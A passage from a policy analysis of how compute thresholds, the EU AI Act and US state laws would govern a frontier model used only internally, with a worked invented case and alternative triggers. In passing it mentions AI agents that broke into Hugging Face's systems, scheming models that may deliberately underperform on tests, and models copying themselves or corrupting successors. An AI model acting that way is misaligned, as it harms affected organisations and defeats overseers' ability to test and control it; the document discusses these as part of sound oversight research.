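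### What should count towards the total?

People who accept a compute threshold still disagree about which computing counts toward it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The US state laws count later modifications of the model but don't mention synthetic data. Epoch AI also asks whether, if a larger model wrote the data for a smaller one, the computing used to train the larger model should count too.

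The answer can change the result. Suppose the larger model in the example generated all 2 × 10^13 tokens on which the company trained the successor. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward step, so producing the data took 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts | Total for the successor | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the US line (10^26)? |
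|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Its own training and the writing of its data | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Both of these and the training of the larger model | 1.46 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

If the larger model wrote only a tenth of the data, the second total would be 8 × 10^24 and the successor would again be below both lines. A company would therefore have some room to avoid the EU's rules through its choice of methods.

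Most large developers now use existing models to write or filter training data, so a rule that counted all the compute used to train every contributing model would eventually cover almost anything they made, including small and weak models. The middle option seems the most defensible, because the company does that computing specifically for the new model and should have records of it. That option would still miss a strong model distilled from a modest amount of very good data.

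### How many models are above the lines?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80, depending on investment) and more than 200 by 2030. The projection leaves out models that their developers never make public, which are the ones for which a duty at training matters most.

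Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the current figure covers too many older models. Yet on Epoch AI's central projection, even 10^26 would soon cover more than 20. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

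Conversely, a high threshold may miss some of the best models. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about three times its training compute. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On these estimates, most of the best models up to September 2025 would have been below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose.

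GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model that gained capability without more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any other known training run. Grok 4's score is uncertain enough that the two models may have been about equal, but its far larger run evidently didn't put it ahead. GPT-4.5 had already been a disappointment for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

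DeepSeek-R1 is a more extreme case. It has about 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained its base model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. That is about a third of the EU threshold, and post-training would not have made up the difference. DeepSeek still reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and Epoch AI believes o1 was above the threshold.

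Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but later guessed in an article that the model cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, which would put it well above 10^26. When developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 would have been a frontier model under California's law.

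Much of this evidence is from 2025, and the pattern may have changed. Epoch AI expected companies to go back to larger training runs, because they could not keep multiplying post-training compute from such a small base for much more than a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run, although it estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. The most likely explanation is that companies have since done larger runs without publishing the figures, and an authority that received notices of training would have known about them.

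### "Only a first filter"

Heim and Koessler's main defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to separate a small group of models that deserve a closer look from the thousands that don't, not measure danger. Tests can then determine what safeguards each model in the group needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly describes the threshold as a way to choose which models should face reporting and evaluation. *Beyond Training*, which is mainly about the computing done when a model is used, still describes training compute as a useful way to screen models.

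Treating compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models. If the first duties are a notice, some security measures and a test plan, a company with a large but harmless model loses little, and the EU lets it argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This defence also helps with cases like GPT-5 and Grok 4, because a first filter doesn't need to rank the leading models correctly as long as it catches all of them.

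It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the threshold misses some dangerous models. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the threshold included, but nobody applies them to a dangerous model that fell below it. The smaller successor in the example would never reach the second stage, however capable it became. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model, but if the model is internal, the Commission would first have to find out that it exists. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

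Legislators could lower the threshold instead. Heim and Koessler suggest leaving a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, which is roughly the compute saving that Epoch AI later attributed to reasoning methods. Lowering the US threshold by that much would bring it to the EU's 10^25 FLOP. But the number of covered models rises quickly as the threshold falls. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. A low threshold is practical only if its duties are very light, such as filing a short notice.

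Another option in Erben and colleagues' study is a threshold set relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. A company could not calculate the threshold itself if a competitor's larger run were secret, so the authority would have to publish a figure. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, and each new figure could apply to runs that start after its publication.

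Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that companies will stop training just below a threshold and so release models that are more prone to errors. This seems unlikely at the frontier, where a few months' lead is worth far more than the cost of publishing a safety framework. It is more plausible for a smaller company whose planned run would only just exceed the threshold. Such a company could also stay below it by other methods that *Beyond Training* lists from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, such as fine-tuning someone else's model or reusing parts of existing ones.

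The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a capability-based definition, updated by a federal body. Such a definition would be closer to the harms the laws are meant to prevent, and it could cover a distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But a developer could not apply it until it had a model to test, so it could not determine which developers must give notice or secure the weights before a run begins. For duties that early, a legislature has to use something the developer already knows, such as compute, spending or facts about the company.

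## What would each rule require of one model that is never released?

In this invented case, a US software company with annual revenue above $500 million has offices in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, where engineers help to build its models and use them. On 1 February 2027, management approves the company's first very large training run, which will use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 120 days from 1 March. At a constant speed, the run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 on day 10 (10 March) and the usual US threshold of 10^26 on day 100 (8 June). It ends on 28 June. Engineers start using snapshots for ordinary programming on day 90 (29 May). From 1 July, the finished model writes code for the software the company sells and runs experiments for the next model, which the company also intends to sell. No one outside the company ever gets access to the model trained in this run.

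This section treats Executive Order 14110, SB 1047, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule as if they were law, although none of them is. It also assumes that Congress does not override the state laws.

### Before the run starts

The Commerce Department could be the first to hear of the run. Its proposed rule would have required companies to report each quarter on runs planned for the next six months, so a company with a plan on 15 October 2026 would have had to report it then. But it is unclear when an intention becomes a plan. If a run counts as planned only once management approves it, on 1 February, the company would have nothing to report in October or January, and its first notice would be due on 15 April, day 46 of the run. Its answers to the department's questions might then arrive in mid-May, two weeks before engineers start using the model.

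The company would probably not have to report its computing cluster. The run averages about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. Even if the chips reach only 40% of their theoretical speed, a cluster built just for this run would have a theoretical peak of about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, well below the order's threshold of 10^20.

SB 1047 might not have covered the model, because it also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations would put this run at about $84 million. Their assumptions were optimistic, so the cost could be higher, but the text that the California Legislature passed would also have raised the $100 million threshold with inflation. The developer would have estimated the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. A state agency could also have changed the 10^26 figure from January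 2027. The analysis here assumes that it did not, and that the run costs enough to meet the threshold.

The company must then have its security, shutdown capability and safety protocol ready before 1 March. It must also publish the protocol and send a copy to California's attorney general, with any permitted redactions in both. If the company rents the chips from a large enough data centre, the data centre's operator must assess whether the company intends to train a covered model.

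Whether the company must notify the European Commission depends on how one reads the AI Act. On the broad reading, which relies on Recital 97, the company's own use of the model in the EU can count as placing it on the market. The company must then notify the Commission without delay and by 15 February at the latest, two weeks after it learned that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP. A company that waited until the run actually passed the threshold might claim to have until 24 March, but that would ignore what it knew in February. On the narrow reading, only release counts, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission about a model it has no plan to release.

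Even on the broad reading, the company would have no duties for the model if Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes covered its use. It is unclear whether the exception would apply.

New York and Illinois both require a disclosure statement before the company develops a frontier model in the state. New York opened registration in November 2026 through a new office, DIGIT, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The company is not yet a frontier developer on that date, so its deadline is in effect the last day of February.

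The statement doesn't mention the model, but filing it may still alert competitors to the training run. The version of the Illinois act that passed the state senate, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the state's emergency management agency to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. This company has never trained a frontier model before, so a competitor who saw its name could infer that a training run of more than 10^26 operations had started or was about to. But if the company didn't file, the penalty of $1,000 a day from 1 March to the end of 2027 would come to only $306,000, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of the computing.

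### While the model is only in training

On 1 March the company becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. California and New York give newcomers no grace period, so the company must have a published safety framework from that day. Illinois does not require one until 2028.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) also requires the company to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and must normally share the reports with its directors each quarter. This may matter more than it seems for a secret model, because nobody outside the company is in a position to complain.

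The state laws' definitions also leave a gap. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, these definitions make this company a frontier developer without a frontier model until 8 June, so it is unclear whether duties concerning "frontier models", such as incident reports, apply before then.

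They probably do. California and New York describe a frontier developer as someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so their legislatures used "frontier model" for a model still in training. The registration rules in New York and Illinois would also make little sense otherwise, since a company can only be developing a model that is unfinished. But a company facing a fine would certainly dispute this reading.

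### When engineers start using snapshots

The same problem arises under SB 1047 on 29 May, when the snapshots have been trained with only 9 × 10^25 operations. If the "covered model" is the one the company set out to train in March, the company must assess it and add safeguards before any engineer uses a snapshot for ordinary programming. It must then send the attorney general a statement of compliance by 28 June, the last day of training. If each snapshot counts separately, the duties begin only with snapshots taken after 8 June, and the statement could be due as late as 8 July or a little after. Engineers could also keep using a May snapshot indefinitely without triggering these duties. The first reading is stronger, because the bill used the same term for the model that a developer was about to train.

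On the broad reading of the AI Act, it is unclear whether the company puts a system into service on 29 May or on 1 July. Pistillo concludes that research, testing and development before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. That suggests the earlier date, because the engineers are already using the snapshots for real work. The company would reply that the engineers are still helping to find faults in an unfinished model. Whichever date is right, the company must meet the duties for models with systemic risk from then on. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must already have been assessing those risks during training.

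It is also unclear whether the company owes the Commission a Model Report. The code requires one when a company places a model on the market, which this company has done on the broad reading. But Kwon and Casper think the main document for an internal system is the company's general safety and security framework, which describes its approach but not the particular model.

On the narrow reading, the company has only put an AI system into service, which brings few duties for a programming assistant.

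California and New York expect the company to review the risks when it decides to use the model "extensively". That could be on 29 May, when the first engineers try it; on 1 July; or on a date in between that the company has defined in its own framework. The company doesn't have to send the review to anyone. Illinois expects no similar review until 2028.

The engineers in the EU office probably work for a separate subsidiary. The state laws probably don't treat a subsidiary as a "third party", so no transparency report would be due. In the EU, however, having a separate subsidiary might help the Commission, because product law requires a transfer between at least two persons, and a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons.

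### From July

Every three months, each large developer must send a summary of its internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT and the Illinois emergency management agency. The statutes do not specify when the first three-month period begins. If it begins on 1 March, the first summary is due around 1 June, when engineers have had the snapshots for three days. The next summary, due around 1 September, would be the first to cover the finished model, which by then will have been in use for two months.

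The Illinois act uses the present tense to define a frontier developer, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. The company could argue that it stopped being a frontier developer when the training run ended on 28 June. A court would probably disagree, because the act also regulates what developers do with finished models. Still, the wording in California and New York ("has trained") leaves less room for that argument.

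Illinois's framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The company must keep the audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". It is unclear what that means for a company that never deploys one, and SB 1047 had a similar flaw.

If an incident occurred at any point, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York, in Illinois and under SB 1047.

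The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not stop the company from training the model or using it internally. Federal officials could demand the code and weights if they knew which company to ask, and they might learn that from the Illinois list.

The table shows what each rule would require, with a question mark wherever the law is unclear. The last column lists the duties that would begin only on release, so the company never owes them in this case.

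| Rule | Training (1 March to 28 June) | Internal use (from 29 May) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Notice to Commerce by October, January or April (?), with answers within 30 days of any questions | No separate duty, but Commerce may ask about it | No separate duty |
| SB 1047, if the run costs enough | Before 1 March: security, shutdown capability, and a protocol with a copy to the attorney general | Before 29 May or from 8 June (?): risk assessment and safeguards. Statement to the attorney general within 30 days of first use | No release if the risk is unreasonable; a further statement (?) |
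| AI Act, broad reading (?) | Notice to the Commission by 15 February | Systemic-risk duties from 29 May or 1 July (?); Model Report (?) | Model Report, if not already due |
| AI Act, narrow reading (?) | Nothing | Nothing for the model; few duties for the system | Notice, Model Report and all the other model duties |
| California (SB 53) | Published framework from 1 March | Review before "extensive" use (?); summaries to the Office of Emergency Services from about June (?) | Public transparency report |
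| New York (RAISE Act) | Disclosure statement before 1 March; published framework from that day | Review before "extensive" use (?); summaries to DIGIT from about June (?) | Public transparency report |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Disclosure statement before 1 March | Summaries to the emergency management agency from about June (?); review from 2028 (?) | Public transparency report |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Code and weights, if officials ask | Code and weights, if officials ask | Compliance with the federal evaluation programme first |

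### If the company releases the model after six months

If the company starts selling access to the model worldwide on 1 January 2028, after using the finished version for six months, its obligations change most under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The company could use the model freely in December, but in January it may not offer it to anyone until it has complied with the federal programme.

The narrow reading of the AI Act also gives a different answer, because the company now places the model on the EU market. Its duties in 2027 depend on when it decided to do so. If it had always meant to sell the model, it should have notified the Commission by 15 February 2027, just as on the broad reading. If it decided only in November, it arguably had no duty to give notice until then, about five months after the run ended. It is unclear whether the two weeks for giving notice would then run from the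 decision, since the Act counts them from when the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission would need the company's internal records to find out when it decided.

All three states now require the transparency report on or before the day of release. The company can reuse its assessments from the summer, but if customers get a version with different safeguards, the assessments should cover that version.

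Release would change the company's duties less under SB 1047, because the company already had to assess the model before its engineers used it. The bill did not make clear whether release required a second statement to the attorney general or whether the one after first use was enough. Once the model was released, the company would clearly have to file a statement every year, which was in doubt while the model stayed internal. Release would not change what the executive order required.

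### If a smaller successor does the work

Suppose instead that in August 2027 the company trains a small model from scratch on text that the larger one wrote. This takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six days at the same speed. The smaller model then takes over all the coding and research and does it equally well.

The successor is as useful and as risky as the larger model, but most of the duties no longer apply to it. Its training run is too small to require a report under the executive order or to fall under SB 1047. The company remains a large frontier developer in California and New York because of the earlier run, so it must keep its framework and its New York registration. But the summaries cover only "frontier models", so the company could stop telling the states about the model it now uses. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not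 require it.

On the broad reading of the AI Act, the successor's duties depend on which computing counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Its own training falls below the threshold, but if the larger model wrote all of the training text, including the computing used to write it brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25. The strictest duties would then still apply, though it is unclear how much of this computing the Commission would insist on counting. The Commission could also designate the successor based on its capabilities. On the narrow reading, the Act still requires nothing, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill still requires nothing unless officials ask.

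The result may change again if the company makes the successor by cutting down and fine-tuning a copy of the larger model. The three state laws add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, so the total would be about 1.26 × 10^26 operations and the copy would be a frontier model. SB 1047 might not have covered the copy, because its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, this fine-tuning would cost about $4 million. That looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have interpreted the bill to cover the copy anyway.

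California's whistleblower protections under SB 53 do not depend on a model's size, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", a term with no computing threshold. If an employee responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents warned the attorney general about a catastrophic danger from the successor, the company could not lawfully retaliate. SB 1047 would also have protected warnings about models too small for its other rules. The Illinois protection is narrower because its definition covers only frontier models.

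### If nobody uses the model in the EU

Suppose finally that the company blocks access from its EU offices and changes nothing else. Only one row of the table changes. On the broad reading of the AI Act, the duties depended on the company using a system in the Union, which it no longer does. If the company planned the block in February, it probably owes the Commission no notice. The narrow reading gives the same answer as before, and none of the American rules depends on what happens in Europe.

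The block would have to be complete, because the AI Act sets no minimum amount of use. One engineer who logs in from Dublin to fix a bug might be enough to put the system into service. It is also unclear whether code that the model writes in California and customers run in Germany counts as output used in the Union. If it does, at most the duties for systems would apply.

The company could try the same thing with New York, but New York's act also covers models developed in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's article *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It would therefore have to keep its New York engineers from building the model as well as from using it. In Illinois, only the disclosure statement has a similar limit, and California's act has none. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations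 on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That test makes sense for a product sold online, but it is unclear how it would apply to a model used only by the developer's own staff.

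## Could duties start at internal use, at a capability or with the company instead?

In the invented case, many of the doubtful dates came from rules on internal use, because the laws don't define when that use begins. A legislature could define that moment, or it could tie duties to something else, such as a dangerous capability found in testing or the amount a company spends on AI. Whichever trigger it chooses, someone has to be able to detect it, and the developer should not be able to avoid it easily.

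### Defining internal use by what the model does

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does. A law could apply when the company relies on the system for important work, when the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. A company could then not escape the law by describing a working system as research.

In the invented case, access to infrastructure would be the easiest of these facts to put a date on, because someone has to give the model permission to change code or start a training run, and the company's systems normally log it. Safeguards might have been reduced even before 29 May, when engineers first used snapshots, since developers often make a helpful-only version during post-training. Reliance would have the vaguest date, because a company may discover that it relies on a model only when the model stops working.

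A company could get around any one of these tests. For example, it could deny the model access to the company's code and have engineers paste in the model's suggestions. A law that applied when any of the three facts was true would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover a helpful-only model that safety researchers keep in a sealed environment to measure its abilities. Kwon and Casper warn that rules on internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. They also concede that regulators could not easily verify these facts and would have to rely on what companies report.

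Their alternative is a cap on the total computing a company may spend running a model before it has to comply. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token it generates. Suppose the cap is 10^23 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 20 researchers run 10,000 copies of the model and each copy produces 100 tokens a second, they reach the cap in about 28 hours. If 5,000 employees use the model to edit emails, at 20,000 tokens each a day, they reach it in 1,000 days. The cap would therefore separate these two kinds of use, which the word "extensively" does not clearly do.

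It is hard to decide which computing counts, because reinforcement learning also involves running the model to generate attempts at tasks. If post-training took a fifth of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run, and a tenth of that went on generating attempts, the model would use 24 times the cap before any engineer used it. A law could exclude training and testing, but the company would then again decide which activities fall into those categories. If the law counted everything, the duties would start during post-training for every large model. That would have advantages, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in training and then in tests, but it would make this a development-stage trigger. The count would also have to carry over between versions, or it would restart from zero with each new snapshot.

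Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a risk report for any internal system that poses a higher risk than every system the developer has released. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out, such as reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read. Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not trigger a report. For a system that needs a report, the developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that using the system is acceptably safe. If the argument later failed, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new one. A report every three months would cover small changes that add up.

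Delaney and colleagues wrote this mainly as guidance for companies, but a statute could adopt it. It would direct most of the work to the riskiest systems, including a small model below every compute threshold. But the developer would still judge its own risk, and a company that had already released a dangerous model would be comparing its internal systems with a lenient standard. Fourteen days is also a long time when an agent can do damage within hours. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems within three days.

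### What should happen before staff get access?

Defining internal use settles when a duty starts, but not what the developer must do. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in 2025, want a formal decision before each advanced model goes into internal use. An internal team would test the model for dangerous abilities, especially scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The team would also test whether the company's controls would still work if the model tried to get around them.

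A separate board would read the results and decide whether staff may use the model, which staff, and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access while the sales team gets none. The company could also limit how much critical code the model may write on its own. The board's members would be independent experts or, once models matter enough to national security, government officials.

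The proposal relies on companies to adopt it voluntarily. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer incentives, such as secure energy supplies or help protecting data centres. In exchange, selected officials would get a system card for each internal model. The public would get only an outline of the company's safety practices, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers.

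Acharya and Delaney make different proposals in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the same year. They are concerned with theft and sabotage by foreign states as well as with models that copy themselves or corrupt their successors. They want the US government to learn more about internal models through expanded evaluations, and to give companies intelligence about who is trying to steal their models. They also want the industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research.

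The main difference is that Apollo's plan depends on when internal use begins, while most of the IAPS plan does not. Guards, staff vetting and warnings about foreign hackers are useful throughout a model's life, so a law could require them without defining internal use. But they would not make anyone stop and check whether a new model is fit to use. Apollo's plan would, and some developers have since adopted similar checks, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's evaluation that can block internal use.

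Apollo's plan has two weak points that a statute would have to address. A company could dismiss an oversight board that says no, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a board's value depends on who can overrule or disband it. Test results can also be misleading, because a scheming model may deliberately do badly.

### Starting duties when a test shows a dangerous ability

A duty could instead begin when a model is found to be able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks, whether the model is in training, in use or on sale. Such a rule would cover the smaller successor in the invented case, which fell below most compute thresholds, once a test revealed the ability.

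AI companies already apply rules of this kind to themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. According to Stix and colleagues, the framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

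In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. That month it also paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is some evidence that a company will act on such a finding before release, but the pause also followed the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell how much the finding contributed. The attack also suggests that OpenAI had set the threshold for safeguards during development too high, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part and OpenAI had rated that model High, not Critical.

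Other developers' frameworks also deal with internal use. Delaney and colleagues quote Google's example measures for "high-stakes internal deployments" where a model might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which contained its promise to pause, defined capability levels and the safeguards required for each, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, the day wider internal use of Mythos Preview began. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on regular risk reports and on outside review of them.

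The California and New York laws let a company change its own trigger if it publishes the new framework within 30 days. A trigger in a statute would be more stable but would still depend on tests that the developer mostly designs and runs. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. They add that experts don't yet agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them.

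The timing of tests also matters. If the company in the invented case tested its model only at the end of training, on 28 June, engineers would already have used snapshots for 30 days. If it tested after every 10^25 operations, it would run 12 rounds of tests, ten days apart, and a new ability could go unnoticed for at most ten days if the tests were good enough to find it. The company would also need to test again after giving the model new tools.

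A legislature could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring tests at set times. It could also borrow OpenAI's wording from August and start the duties when a developer *cannot rule out* the ability, so that a company would gain nothing by remaining ignorant. The early version of SB 1047 set a similar standard before training, when no test results could exist. The standard is fairer after testing, but it would cover more and more models as they become too capable for the tests to rule out the ability, as Anthropic's strongest models have.

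The government could also do the testing itself. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. This takes the judgment away from the developer, but only if the developer chooses to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework, and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but it would be a serious flaw in a binding law because a company could not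 tell in advance whether the law applied to it.

Kwon and Casper suggest starting duties at events that depend less on test scores. Duties could start when a company uses a model for a task on a published list, connects it to a new high-stakes application, or reports a pattern of worrying incidents. The list might include writing the training code for another model. The company's records would show when that work began, even if no test had detected the ability that made the work dangerous.

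### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to large AI developers and cover all their risky activities. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

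Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a model's safety depends on the company's monitoring, security and staff. US law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a drug changes little once it is on the market, but it supervises the bank itself because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a research discovery that would let a rival state build powerful models. Or it might use two models together that are safer apart, such as a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some. A law that assesses models one by one could miss both risks.

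The approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. A company could not avoid the duty by calling a new model an update, but it would still be the first to judge which decisions are major.

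In the invented case, a company-based law would have covered the smaller successor as soon as the company trained it, because the duties would not depend on the model's size. The state laws already work partly this way, through a revenue test. A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up that sells nothing. Spending is fairly easy to check as well, because companies keep accounts and investors want to see them.

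A company could avoid a spending test by dividing its spending among affiliates. Three sister companies that each spent $400 million would all fall below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this before, for example through rules that treat banks under common control as one group. They also expect such arrangements to be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading companies. That seems right for subsidiaries but is less clear for a joint venture or a start-up that depends on a larger company's chips, so a statute should state how to add up spending in those cases.

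Small firms with strong models are a bigger problem. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a firm could train a frontier model, pay for staff and experiments, and still spend well below $1 billion. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model could spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first.

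The sample wording also has a smaller gap. If a company spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and $500 million in 2027, the law would stop applying to it in 2028, even if it still used the model it trained in 2026. A legislature could fix this by keeping the company covered for as long as it has the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a combination, in which one large training run brings a company under the law and the duties then cover everything it does. They consider this a sensible intermediate step. It would cover a company whose frontier training run cost too little to meet a spending test, but not a small firm with a strong distilled model.

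### A different duty at each stage

A law can also combine several triggers, as SB 1047 partly did. A fuller version could require notice at training, reporting under Delaney and colleagues' rules, and a public report at release. The table applies this scheme to the invented case.

| Stage | Duty | Date in the invented case | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the authority; secure and contain the run; write a test plan | By 1 March | What the model will be able to do, and how staff will use it |
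| Before internal use | Assess the model; decide who may use it; send the authority a confidential report | Before 29 May | Behaviour that appears only in long, varied work |
| During internal use | New report within 14 days if the safety case fails; short report every three months | From 29 May | Up to two weeks of riskier use |
| Release | Publish a report | Never | Models that stay internal |

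The assessment before internal use would do most to close the gap left by a duty at release. Delaney and colleagues organise it around means, motive and opportunity, so a developer would explain whether the model could do serious harm, whether it shows any tendency to, and whether the company's controls would give it the chance. The same questions apply to employees who might misuse the model. Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the first argument to fail will be that a model lacks the means to do serious harm. They would have the developer send the details about employees to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because describing the company's defences would help anyone planning to get round them.

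Adding checkpoints causes delays. Suppose a company makes 12 internal versions of a model in a year. If every version needed a full two-week assessment, one after another, staff would spend 24 weeks waiting. If only the three versions that clearly raise the risk needed one, they would wait six weeks, or less if the company reused recent test results, which Delaney and colleagues allow. A 24-hour review like Anthropic's would take three days for those three versions, but Anthropic's review missed the most worrying behaviour. Even a single two-week wait is a noticeable delay, since METR found that the best internal models were only about two months ahead of public ones.

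Confidentiality is another problem, as it was with the Commerce Department's proposed reports. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney want more oversight of unreleased models but insist on protecting those models from competitors, hackers and hostile states. An authority that can't keep the reports secure should probably ask for less detail, or inspect the records at the company.

Duties that begin before release also need penalties that matter to a company with no customers for the model. Kwon and Casper's options include fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing other models until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal model can do. Personal liability may be the most useful for a developer that sells nothing, because it depends on neither revenue nor release. None of these penalties can be applied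 unless somebody discovers the violation, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

### The case for waiting until release

Someone who wants release to remain the only trigger could accept that internal use carries risks and still object to regulating it. They could argue that a company already has a reason to be careful, because it bears much of the loss when it damages its own systems. On this view, the few officials who understand frontier AI would do more good examining products that millions of people use than reading reports on experiments. Early rules would also slow research in the countries that adopt them while developers elsewhere carry on. Executive Order 14409 reflects part of this outlook, since it warns against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary government review just before release.

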